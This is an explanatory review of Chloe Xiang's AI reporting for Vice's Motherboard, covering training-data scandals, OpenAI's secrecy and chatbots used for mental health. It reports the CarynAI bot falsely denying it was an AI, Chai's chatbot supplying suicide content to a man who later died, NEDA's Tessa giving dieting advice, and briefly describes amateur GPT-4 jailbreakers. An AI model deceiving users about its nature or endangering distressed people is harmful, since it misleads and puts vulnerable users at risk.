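# Chloe Xiang's AI reporting for Vice's Motherboard, 2022 and 2023

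## What was Chloe Xiang's job at Motherboard, and what did the beat produce?

Chloe Xiang is a writer and photographer who reported on artificial intelligence in 2022 and 2023 for Motherboard, Vice's science and technology section. Vice began as an alternative magazine in Montreal in the 1990s and, according to Fortune (2023), won a young audience around the world with documentary-style video. It shared a Pulitzer Prize in 2020, and its programme *Vice News Tonight* won several Emmys, but by May 2023 the company was bankrupt. Xiang's AI stories ran in the year before the bankruptcy and the weeks just after it, when chatbots were turning from a specialist interest into a mass-market product.

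A few terms recur throughout her work. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other media after learning from large collections of examples, called training data. Techdirt's *AI Art Is Eating The World* (2022) contrasted it with older "analytical" AI, which only examines existing data, and traced the craze to DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that turns a written description into a picture. A large language model is a system trained on text to predict what comes next. It is the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. A closed model is one whose parameters, and often its training data and methods, the company keeps secret. One example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which Xiang covered on its release in March 2023.

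### Image generators, before ChatGPT

The earliest AI story that can be tied to Xiang by name is "ISIS Executions and Non-Consensual Porn Are Powering AI Art", a September 2022 piece about training data that came out two months before ChatGPT. She explained it on the section's podcast, Cyber, in an episode with nearly the same title. Image generators need billions of pictures to learn from, and their makers collect them from the open web. The web contains execution videos, child abuse material and sexual images published without consent, and some of that ends up in the training data.

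Stable Diffusion, one of the leading image generators, was trained on images from LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5.8 billion images paired with captions. The dataset's makers started from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and used an existing model called CLIP to keep the pairs whose captions matched the images. This filter didn't check whether the people pictured had consented to the use of their images.

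Later evidence supports the story's premise better than its headline. In December 2023 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the dataset, had taken it down after a study by the Stanford Internet Observatory. The Stanford team had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material and had outside confirmation for 1,008 of them. Messages on LAION's public chat server indicated that its leaders had known of the possibility since 2021. The Stanford researchers thought the material probably had some influence on what a model produces, but they did not claim that the influence was drastic, so "powering" is too strong a word for this part of the data. The study did not count execution images.

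By December 2022 Xiang had moved on to the people who prepare the data. Her feature, Vice's *AI Isn’t Artificial or Intelligent*, follows Krystal Kauffman, who had worked for seven years on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where businesses pay people by the task. One task was to repeat a phrase six times so that a system could learn to recognise different voices. Kauffman also helped lead Turkopticon, a non-profit group that campaigns for these workers. The most specific reporting in the piece covers one of the group's disputes, with a client calling itself AI Insights that had posted more than 70,000 tasks and then rejected all the work. Under the marketplace's rules the client could keep the results and pay nothing, while the rejections lowered the workers' approval ratings and so their chances of getting better-paid jobs.

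Kauffman said that when Amazon answered complaints at all, it replied that it did not intervene between workers and clients. Amazon told Xiang that clients reject fewer than one per cent of tasks overall, that it monitors mass rejections and that it had improved its process since the incident. These accounts are compatible, because a worker can have a whole week's work rejected even when the overall rate is low.

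Xiang credited other sources for some of the feature's facts. TIME magazine had found content moderators at Sama, a contractor for Facebook's parent company Meta, taking home as little as $1.50 an hour. A 2021 academic paper compared the pay of Samasource workers, around $8 a day, with the $19 million the company made in 2019. Xiang interviewed one of that paper's authors, Chinasa T. Okolo of Cornell University. She also interviewed Kelle Howson of the Oxford Internet Institute, who described AI as a global supply chain with most of its labour in poorer countries and most of its customers in rich ones. The feature added the connection between these cases and the new image generators, whose training pictures and captions are also human work, in this case unpaid.

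The technical passages are weaker, though their two errors don't undermine the argument about labour. Xiang groups image generators with "large language models", but Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a different design that learns to recover a picture from random noise. She also describes LAION-5B as a collection of images, when it is a list of links to them.

Writers other than Xiang wrote most of Motherboard's stories about artists, at least among those with a clear author. Matthew Gault wrote the 2022 story *An AI-Generated artwork won first place at a state fair*, which reported human competitors' anger at the result, according to the University of Regensburg's catalogue entry. In 2021, Mordechai Rorvig wrote *AI-Generated Art Scene Explodes as Hackers Create Groundbreaking New Tools*, which, according to the University of Notre Dame's summary, was about hobbyists who combined open-source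 programs into image generators.

### Was she the main AI reporter?

In its notes to a Motherboard podcast episode on the data-worker feature, Vice described Xiang only as a "Motherboard writer", so the case for calling her the site's main reporter on generative AI has to be based on her bylines.

In a sample of 35 stories from Xiang's author page at Vice, 30 are about AI. The sample comes from three versions of the page, each listing twelve stories, newest first. One version dates from about March 2023, one from the end of May, and the most recent covers 30 May to 6 July. One story appears twice. The five stories that aren't about AI cover a proposed TikTok ban, Meta's Threads app, a website advertising fake hormone pills to trans people, an alleged craft of "non-human origin" and a very deep hole in China. The most recent list appears to be the first page of thirteen, so 35 stories would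 be less than a quarter of her total.

The two later lists together cover the whole period from the start of the Hollywood writers' strike in early May to 6 July. Xiang's name appeared on 23 stories in that time, or roughly two and a half a week, and 19 of them were on AI. All three lists date from 2023, so it is harder to tell how much her output grew after ChatGPT's release. The change in subject is clearer, since her identifiable stories from 2022 are about image generators and data workers, while 11 of the 30 AI headlines from 2023 contain "GPT".

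Vice's topic page for AI, which covers late May and early June 2023, provides a second check. Six of its twelve entries match stories on Xiang's lists. Two others are a podcast episode and a profile of the musician Weyes Blood, so she wrote six of the ten AI news stories and features on the page. "Main reporter on generative AI" is therefore a fair description of how much she wrote in the spring of 2023, but it would be an overstatement for 2022, and she did not cover the subject alone. Gault shared the byline on the drone story of 1 June 2023, in which a US Air Force official withdrew a claim about an AI drone killing its operator. Janus Rose, a senior editor at Motherboard, also wrote about AI. Rose's stories on Vice from around the turn of 2024 include pieces on deepfake legislation, the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and the discovery of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B.

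The wider desk was also busy with AI coverage. Vice's ChatGPT topic page from February and March 2023 includes articles about a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions because it was swamped with AI-written stories, and about Vanderbilt University's apology for using ChatGPT to write an email about a mass shooting.

### The kinds of story

Most of Xiang's 30 AI stories look like short news items. On 7 June 2023, for example, she reported that the US Defense Department could now use GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud service for government. Such items depend on an announcement, a court filing or a hearing, and several outlets usually have the same facts on the same day. Motherboard's versions often differed in tone. A 1 June story was headlined "Judge Bans AI-Generated Filings In Court Because It Just Makes Stuff Up". Editors commonly write headlines, so the joke may not be Xiang's,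 but the attitude is typical of the section.

A smaller group of Xiang's articles explained research papers. In March 2023 she covered a study that used AI to reconstruct still images from recordings of brain activity, and in May she covered a similar study on video. Motherboard also published longer explanatory work. *Scientists Increasingly Can’t Explain How AI Works*, published at the beginning of November 2022 with support from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, covered the "black box" problem, in which developers can see what goes into a neural network and what comes out but often cannot say why the one led to the other. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Motherboard that such systems are easy to train and much harder to check. The computer scientist Jeff Clune answered that they outperform more transparent models on many tasks, and that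 it might be better to test them rigorously, as people test one another, than to insist on explanations.

Original investigations, in which Motherboard established the central facts itself, were rarer because they take longer. The clearest candidate in the sample is the March 2023 story on Koko, a mental health non-profit that tested an intervention on at-risk teenagers it had found on social media. The feature on data workers combines original reporting on the AI Insights dispute with TIME's reporting on Sama.

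Opinion appears mainly in headlines that state a conclusion, such as "Threads' Instagram 'Trap' Shows Why Facebook Should Have Been Broken Up Years Ago", the last story on Xiang's list, from 6 July 2023. The closest equivalent on AI is an early May piece about the writers' strike, which acknowledged that GPT-4 could not do the writers' jobs but predicted that the studios would try to use it anyway.

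### A paid girlfriend called Caryn

One article from May 2023 combines two further kinds of story, the follow-up and the first-person product test. Sternlicht (2023) had reported on CarynAI, a "virtual girlfriend" modelled on the influencer Caryn Marjorie, in *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI’s technology*, published in Fortune on 9 May. Marjorie and a team of developers had combined 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos with GPT-4. Customers paid a dollar a minute to talk to it and spent $70,000 in the first week, according to The Conversation.

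Xiang signed up herself within about a week of the Fortune report. Her article was titled "My AI Girlfriend Charges $1/Minute and Only Wants to Talk About Sex". BroBible's *The AI Clone Of A 24-Year-Old Snapchat Star Went Completely Rogue* reproduces some of the exchanges. When Xiang asked about the technology behind the bot, it denied being an AI and said it was a real woman in love with her. When she asked whether they could go skiing in the Alps, its reply described snow and a fireplace, then sex.

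Before Motherboard's report, Sternlicht had found that the bot readily engaged with sexual advances, although Marjorie had told Sternlicht that it did not. Contributors to The Conversation later had the same experience, so Xiang's result doesn't rest on a single odd conversation. The denial is the more troubling part of Xiang's test, because a paying customer asked directly what she was talking to and got a false answer.

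BroBible's 2024 retelling presents Xiang's test as the discovery that the clone had "gone rogue" after more than a year in service. She actually ran the test within days of the launch, so the bot had behaved this way from the start. The bot did not last long. Police arrested the chief executive of Forever Voices, the company that hosted it, over an attempted arson. Marjorie sold the rights to a second company, which made a tamer version that she closed in early 2024. She said the bot's replies to its users disturbed her most.

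### The end of the desk

Vice filed for bankruptcy on 15 May 2023, the day before OpenAI's chief executive appeared at a congressional hearing that Xiang covered. Fortune blamed advertisers, who were cutting their spending and shifting more of the rest to Facebook, Google and TikTok. Vice filed so that it could sell itself to its lenders. Reuters' *Vice Media files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy to facilitate sale* (2023) put their offer at about $225 million as a credit bid, in which the lenders would count money Vice already owed them towards the price. The lenders, led by Fortress Investment Group, later agreed to pay $350 million for Vice and its brands, including Motherboard, according to The Desk.

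Motherboard's two top editors, Jason Koebler and Emanuel Maiberg, left after the sale. Three weeks later, The Daily Beast reported, they started 404 Media with Samantha Cole, a senior editor, and Joseph Cox, a senior writer. The four own the outlet, which relies on subscriptions and opened on 22 August 2023. Xiang was not one of the founders, and her last listed story for Motherboard had appeared more than six weeks before the launch. Her biography at Harvard Review says she is the founder and editor-in-chief of Keke Magazine and manages social media for The New Yorker.

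## What did she report about secrecy at OpenAI?

Xiang published her two main stories about OpenAI about two weeks apart, one before and one after GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023. In the first she argued that the company had given up its founding promises, and in the second she reported how little it would disclose about GPT-4. She used no leaked documents or inside sources for either. Almost all the facts were already public, so the stories depend on how well she selected and interpreted them.

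### The founding promises

*OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not To Be* (Xiang, 2023) begins with a blog post that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had published the previous Friday. Altman wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with human-level abilities, would benefit all of humanity. Xiang compared this with OpenAI's founding statement from 2015, when it was a non-profit research organisation. Its founders, who included Altman and Elon Musk, said its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They also said they would encourage researchers to share papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world.

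She then described how OpenAI moved away from that position. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources". In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" arm, whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft soon invested $1 billion. The same year OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first held it back, citing possible misuse. It eventually released GPT-2, but it licensed the next model, GPT-3, exclusively to Microsoft and kept the code to itself. By early 2023 it had a multi-billion-dollar partnership with Microsoft and was working with the consultancy Bain to bring its systems to Coca-Cola. Xiang agreed with Musk and other critics that the company was now "powered by speed and profit", and she asked readers to consider whether it deserved their trust.

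None of these facts was new. Xiang took them from OpenAI's posts, an interview in The New Yorker and Karen Hao, a reporter who had spent three days at the company for a 2020 article. Hao had found that competition and pressure for funding were making the company less open. The criticisms from the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were tweets, and OpenAI did not respond to Xiang's request for comment. The story is best read as an argument. Its contribution was to put the sequence of events in one place when ChatGPT had just made the company famous.

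The argument has some weak points. OpenAI had promised to encourage publication, not to publish every model. Xiang also misread one of its reasons for offering GPT-3 only through an API, a connection to a model that runs on the company's own computers. OpenAI had written that it was hard for anyone except larger companies to benefit from the underlying technology. She called this a bias towards helping large companies, but OpenAI meant that an API would let smaller ones benefit too.

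She was also wrong to write that OpenAI "shed its non-profit status" in 2019. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and kept the non-profit above it, as an article from Tufts University's Fletcher School explains. The non-profit's board was still powerful enough to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days.

### What readers made of it

People who follow technology shared the story widely. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not To Be* (2023), a forum thread that opened the same day, drew 115 comments. The blog post *OpenAI Is Today Unrecognizable* (2023) quoted the story at length and credited Hacker News, another forum, for the link. The newsletter Portside emailed the full text to its readers. The Kottke.org post *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not to Be* consisted of a link and a remark that people should stop believing "hardcore capitalists"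 who make such promises.

Many Slashdot commenters were just as cynical, and some wondered why anyone had expected venture capitalists to give things away. Others objected to the story itself. One called it "somewhat loaded" because the move to a for-profit structure was four years old and the profit cap had been a way to give employees a stake. Another doubted that a tool for completing code could have caused thousands of layoffs at Google. That commenter had a point, because Xiang had mentioned the tool and the layoffs in the same sentence without giving any evidence that one led to the other.

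Several commenters also rejected the idea of Musk as the wronged founder, because he had hired OpenAI staff for his car company, Tesla. OpenAI made a similar case in December 2024, saying that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company in 2017 and had left after failing to get control of it. This is OpenAI's side of a bitter dispute. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that in May 2026 Musk lost his $150 billion case over the company's change of direction. The jury was deciding whether Musk had a legal claim, which is a narrower question than whether OpenAI had kept its word.

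The better defence of OpenAI is that it needed money. Xiang attributed the 2019 change to a wish to compete with companies like Google, but training large models also takes a great deal of computing power. According to the Fletcher School article, OpenAI created the subsidiary to pay for its models, and by 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. It's hard to imagine a charity raising that from donations. The cost explains why OpenAI needed investors, but it explains the secrecy only indirectly, through the obvious reason a company selling access to a model has not to give the model away.

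### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 98-page technical report that listed the company as its only author. OpenAI said in the report that, because of competition and safety, it would not give details of the model's size or design, hardware, computing power, training data or training method. Xiang covered the reaction in *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* for Vice. She interviewed the researchers Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools, and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University. She took the rest from tweets and from interviews in other outlets.

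Luccioni complained that she could not verify or replicate the results. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4's ability to pass the bar exam, for example, but a high score means less if the questions were in the training data, and nobody outside the company could check. She also objected that OpenAI had not disclosed the hours people worked rating and labelling its data or the emissions from training.

Ben Schmidt, of the data company Nomic, argued that without the training data it was impossible to know the model's biases, and so where people should avoid using it. "Impossible" is too strong, because researchers can find some biases by testing a finished product. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in their 2018 study "Gender Shades", which showed that commercial facial recognition systems made the most errors on women with darker skin. Access to the training data would mainly help researchers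 find the cause of a bias and know where to look for others.

Schmidt's point about copyright is harder to answer. He suspected that OpenAI was hiding its data partly to avoid lawsuits like the one artists had brought against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Those artists could look up their own pictures in LAION-5B because that dataset was public, and the Stanford researchers who later found child abuse material in it depended on the same access. Schmidt had no direct evidence of OpenAI's motive, but hiding the data makes it harder for people to find out whether they have grounds to sue.

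Xiang quoted interviews with The Verge and MIT Technology Review in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same. On safety, he said that things become complicated whenever a model reaches a new level of capability. He said "we were wrong" about OpenAI's early openness, and predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

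Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech replied on Twitter that OpenAI was simply protecting its place in the market, since anyone with enough resources could do the same work. Xiang sided with the critics, writing that secrecy would not remove GPT-4's faults and that they would stay hidden until somebody found them by chance.

Sutskever's two reasons don't cover everything OpenAI withheld. Publishing a powerful model or its method could help people misuse it, but it is difficult to see how anyone could misuse the number of hours that data workers put in, or the emissions from training. Competition explains more of what OpenAI withheld, because rivals could learn from the model's size, design and computing budget. Another blogger, in *OpenAI Is Everything It Promised Not to Be*, connected the two stories and asked why a company that could have foreseen these problems still kept "open" in its name.

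### Secret models and models nobody understands

Even if OpenAI had published everything, nobody could have fully explained GPT-4's behaviour. Xiang had covered this "black box" problem four months earlier in an explainer for Vice. One of her examples was AI that can guess a person's race from an X-ray, although scientists do not know how it does so.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had warned in a paper that people who get used to accepting unexplained answers would not notice if the answers became wrong or manipulative. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Xiang that developers tend to write explanations based on what they find important, which may not be what users need.

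The explainer has a technical error similar to the one in her feature on data workers. Xiang described generative adversarial networks as a contest in which the winning model goes on to face another opponent. In fact, the method trains two networks together, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones.

Xiang's February story mixed two problems, OpenAI's secrecy and the lack of understanding of how its model works. ChatGPT broke down when users typed in certain odd words, and she wrote that nobody could say exactly why because OpenAI had not shared the code. She then added that the company probably did not fully understand the model either. If so, the code alone would not have explained the breakdowns. OpenAI could end its secrecy by publishing, but explaining a network takes research that may not succeed. The two problems are still connected, because outside researchers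 can only study the inside of a model if they have a copy of it.

### Amateur testers and a lawsuit

Some people tried to learn about GPT-4 by getting around its restrictions. In Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*, Xiang interviewed Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington who ran a website for jailbreakers. Albert worried less about a chatbot swearing than about later models whose values companies would settle "behind the closed doors". He wanted OpenAI to state those values precisely and let the public comment on them. Aviv Ovadya, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, had tweeted that this kind of testing was far from sufficient. The amateurs could show how the model responded to jailbreaks, but they could not find out what OpenAI had trained it on.

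Sixteen anonymous plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in San Francisco on 28 June 2023. According to the opening of Xiang's story, reproduced in RightsTech's *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for $3 Billion Over Alleged ChatGPT ‘Privacy Violations’* (2023), they accused OpenAI of secretly taking 300 billion words from the internet without people's consent and without registering as a data broker. Fortune reported that they also accused the company of collecting data through products that had built in ChatGPT, including private conversations on Slack and financial information from Stripe. Neither outlet presented these allegations as findings.

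Werdmuller wrote a short blog post about the story, *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for $3 Billion Over Alleged ChatGPT 'Privacy Violations'*. He thought such cases should focus on how companies use the data, and that scraping, the automated copying of web pages, needs protection.

### OpenAI since 2023

OpenAI has become more of a business since Xiang wrote about it. In October 2025 it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Quartz noted that it can give employees shares and raise money from investors as other companies do. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured.

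The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still has formal control, but critics of the deal doubt that this means much. *OpenAI Report Card*, their review a year later, pointed out that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors did not also sit on the company's board. Xiang was right about the direction OpenAI was taking, though the non-profit, whose end she described, still exists.

She had also asked whether OpenAI would keep its technology closed. It has since opened some of it. On 5 August 2025, the company released a family of open-weight models, as Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) announced. The weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. OpenAI has not done the same for its strongest models. It listed nine releases between July and early November 2026, including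 GPT-6 Astra, and described none of them as open-weight.

Releasing a model's weights also leaves most of the 2023 complaints unresolved, because the weights do not reveal the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of its data that the standard definition of open source requires.

### How much AI companies disclose now

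The best figures on disclosure come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on 100 points of transparency. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. OpenAI's score dropped 14 points from 2024 to 2025. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, it went from second place to second-to-last. Some of the fall may come from the scoring, since the researchers changed the questions and raised the standard for several of them in 2025.

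OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI were among the companies that scored zero for basic information about their models in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That category includes model size and design, which OpenAI withheld for GPT-4 in March 2023. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so Luccioni's objection applies to other companies too.

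Kambhampati had told Xiang that other companies seemed to be following OpenAI into a "proprietary" phase, and the scores fit that view. They can't show that GPT-4 started the trend, because the index began seven months after GPT-4's release. Not every AI business needs secrecy. IBM scored 95, although it isn't competing to build the most capable model.

Sutskever's safety argument is stronger now than it was in 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reported that the company's new model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can restrict or withdraw a model on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

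How much safety this adds depends on the competition, and Riedl's reply still looks right on this point too. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were only about four months behind closed ones, so one company's restraint may delay a dangerous ability without preventing its spread. Mozilla bases its case for openness on ownership, citing a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

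OpenAI has since tried allowing outside checks without publishing its models. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations would work on its premises to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors may be able to verify some claims that Luccioni could not. The arrangement doesn't help writers or artists who want to know whether OpenAI trained on their work.

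## What did she report about chatbots that took the place of people?

Between January and May 2023, Xiang reported on three organisations whose chatbots answered people in distress: Koko, a mental health non-profit; Chai, a companion app; and the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Not all of these chatbots used generative AI, which matters for understanding what went wrong in each case.

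### Koko's two experiments

Koko ran a peer-support service on the chat platform Discord. A chatbot asked users what was troubling them and passed the answer to another user, who wrote back. In January 2023 Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, tweeted that Koko had supported about 4,000 people with the help of OpenAI's GPT-3, which wrote replies under human supervision. Users rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone, and response times halved. But Morris said the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty".

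Xiang collected the objections in Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). Elizabeth Marquis, a user-experience researcher, noted that Morris had mentioned neither a consent process nor an ethics review. Luke Stark of Western University in Ontario objected to deceiving people who might be vulnerable. Morris replied that the messages had carried the words "written in collaboration with kokobot" from the start, that the trial was exempt from informed consent, and that he had already withdrawn the feature. If the label appeared as he described, the charge of deception is weak. The complaint about ethics review is stronger, because he did not claim that anyone outside Koko had checked the plan.

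Xiang mistakenly wrote in her article that response "rates" had fallen by half, when Morris had said response times. The error makes the trial look worse than it was. In May she wrote that users had been disturbed to find they "had been talking to a bot", the misreading Morris had tried to correct in January. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* included his statement that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, still states in the title of *Incident 449* that the company "misled" participants.

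While reporting on the tweets, Motherboard found a preprint, a paper released before peer review, about a separate Koko experiment from August and September 2022. According to Motherboard's March 2023 story, reproduced on downes.ca, Koko searched posts on platforms such as Tumblr and Discord for more than a thousand keywords suggesting a risk of self-harm. It sent users who had posted them to its own platform, where they saw a privacy policy and terms of service, and a chatbot asked what they were struggling with.

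If the answer indicated a risk, Koko randomly assigned the user to one of two groups. The control group got a crisis hotline number. The other group got a one-minute exercise in which they identified what had upset them, how they might cope and whom they could talk to. The exercise included pictures of cats and ended with a safety plan and hotline details. Koko followed up ten minutes later.

Of the 374 participants, those who did the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness and were more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources they received. The results are promising for such a short exercise, but ten minutes is too soon to show whether it kept anyone safe. Morris told Motherboard that Koko had also looked at longer-term effects, but the story includes no figures for them. The exercise was a scripted questionnaire, so the result has no bearing on generative AI. The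 participants were 18 to 25, so only the youngest could be the "teens" in Motherboard's headline.

Participants had consented only by accepting the terms of service, at a time when Koko considered them at risk. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the experiment "completely, horribly unethical". Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute objected that it did not protect anyone it made feel worse, and that the personal details Koko collected could identify participants. Morris answered that another consent step would have driven many people away from the help Koko offered. He declined to say whether participants had meaningfully consented.

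His co-author Jessica Schleider, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, said the university's review board had ruled her team's part "not human subjects research" because the team only analysed anonymised data that Koko had collected.

Morris has a point about consent, since a long form could put off somebody in a crisis, and review boards do sometimes waive the requirement. But they do so after weighing the risks, and Schleider's answer covers only what happened at Stony Brook. Neither told Motherboard that an independent body had reviewed Koko's part, the part that involved the participants.

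This was the most original of Xiang's stories about chatbots and mental health, and other outlets picked it up. Malwarebytes' *"Just awful" experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023) repeated the word "teens" in its headline but gave the correct ages in the article.

### Chai and the ELIZA effect

The Belgian newspaper La Libre broke the next story in late March 2023, when it interviewed the widow of a man in his thirties whom it called Pierre. According to La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), Pierre had become obsessed with climate change and withdrawn from his family. For the last six weeks of his life, he talked morning and evening to a chatbot named Eliza. It almost never disagreed with him, wrote that it would stay with him "forever", and did not direct him to help when he spoke of dying. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive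 without it.

Xiang credited La Libre for all of this in Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023). She also interviewed the founders of Chai, the app Pierre had used. One of them, William Beauchamp, told her that the company had "worked around the clock" on a feature that showed a helpful message whenever a user raised an unsafe subject, and he sent a picture of it working. Motherboard then tried the app and found that it still produced dangerous material about suicide on request. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* lists Vice's report and one by the Belgian newspaper De Standaard, which tested the same technology and found that it could encourage suicide.

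Xiang also explained the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a program with understanding and feelings because it answers them in ordinary language. The effect is named after ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. It could only reflect users' words back to them, yet people had long and deep conversations with it, and Weizenbaum was so disturbed that he began to speak out against AI. Large language models make the illusion more convincing because they can produce new sentences about love or jealousy that fit the conversation.

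Chai had encouraged this. It made its model by further training GPT-J, a free model from the research group EleutherAI. Co-founder Thomas Rianlan told Xiang that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, since Chai itself had worked to make the model "more emotional, fun and engaging." His admission is the most useful detail in her story because it shows that Pierre's attachment came partly from Chai's choices, not only from his own mistake about how computers work.

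Xiang's reporting does not establish that the chatbot, Eliza, caused Pierre's death. He had been through a crisis a year earlier, long before he found Eliza. His wife had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him. Another psychiatrist, whom he consulted from time to time, shared his widow's view of the chatbot. But nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote at the time that such deaths generally have several causes. He thought the chatbot may have contributed, and that any competent professional would have recognised the danger and urged immediate care.

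A reader replied to Marcus by asking how Eliza differed from Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people once blamed for a wave of suicides. One difference is that Eliza's replies followed Pierre's reasoning and reinforced it, while a novel is the same for every reader.

Marcus also corrected headlines that blamed ChatGPT. Xiang had identified the right model, and her headline attributed the claim about the chatbot's role to the widow. Some outlets that used her story were less careful. AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* credited her by name but added that Pierre had severe depression, a diagnosis that appears in neither her account nor La Libre's. *Man commits suicide after talking with AI Chatbot, says widow* (Uson, 2023) also drew on Vice to report the case to readers in the Philippines.

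### The eating disorder helpline

NEDA had run a helpline for more than 20 years, with a few paid staff and many volunteers. On 31 March 2023, its board chair told the staff on a call that it would close the service, "with a transition to Tessa", a chatbot, around 1 June. NPR obtained a recording of the call and broadcast its report on 24 May. The call came four days after the workers notified NEDA that their vote to unionise had been certified, according to the written version, WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

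In *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization*, Xiang credited NPR for the recording. She took much of the workers' side from *A Union Busting Chatbot?*, a 2023 Labor Notes article by Abbie Harper, one of the four union members. Harper wrote that they had asked for better staffing and training, not more money, and that the closure was "union busting, plain and simple". Motherboard added statements from the union and NEDA, and an interview with the psychologist who led Tessa's development. It also tried the chatbot, which introduced itself and then failed to respond to "I'm feeling down" and "I hate my body".

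NEDA denied that the closure was related to the union. It told NPR that contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic, that many callers were in crises its volunteers weren't trained to handle, and that some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply. These problems were real, and Harper herself described a sharp rise in emergencies. They give NEDA a motive other than retaliation, but they don't explain why it acted within days of the certification.

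No court or labour board settled the question. Elizabeth Meisenzahl reported in The American Prospect that the workers negotiated severance pay instead of pursuing a case, partly because NEDA, if it lost, could have rehired them and then lawfully dismissed them.

A NEDA spokesperson also told Motherboard that Tessa was "NOT a replacement for the Helpline", which seems to contradict the recording. The spokesperson said Tessa was a rule-based chatbot, one that follows scripted paths and does not generate new text. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis and her team had built it to teach a course on body image. In one small study, students who used it had fewer concerns about weight and shape than a control group six months later. The team had also found that the scripts could produce inappropriate replies, as when Tessa congratulated a user who had answered a question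 about healthy goals with "Don't eat".

On 30 May, two days before the helpline was due to close, NEDA withdrew Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, had posted screenshots of it advising her to restrict calories and lose weight. Chris Morris reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Fortune, 2023) that NEDA had at first called her complaint a lie.

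Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) gave the explanation in June. Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature the year before. Its chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it. NEDA's description of Tessa was therefore already out of date when Motherboard and NPR published it. Generative AI may not explain every failure. Cass said an earlier complaint, about advice on "healthy" snacks, concerned scripted text, though Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

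This story spread more widely than the other two. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 545* lists 46 reports, and Motherboard's two are at the top. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell called Xiang's first story "great great reporting" in a tweet that Braun (2023) shared, and the blog 512 Pixels quoted the second and credited Xiang.

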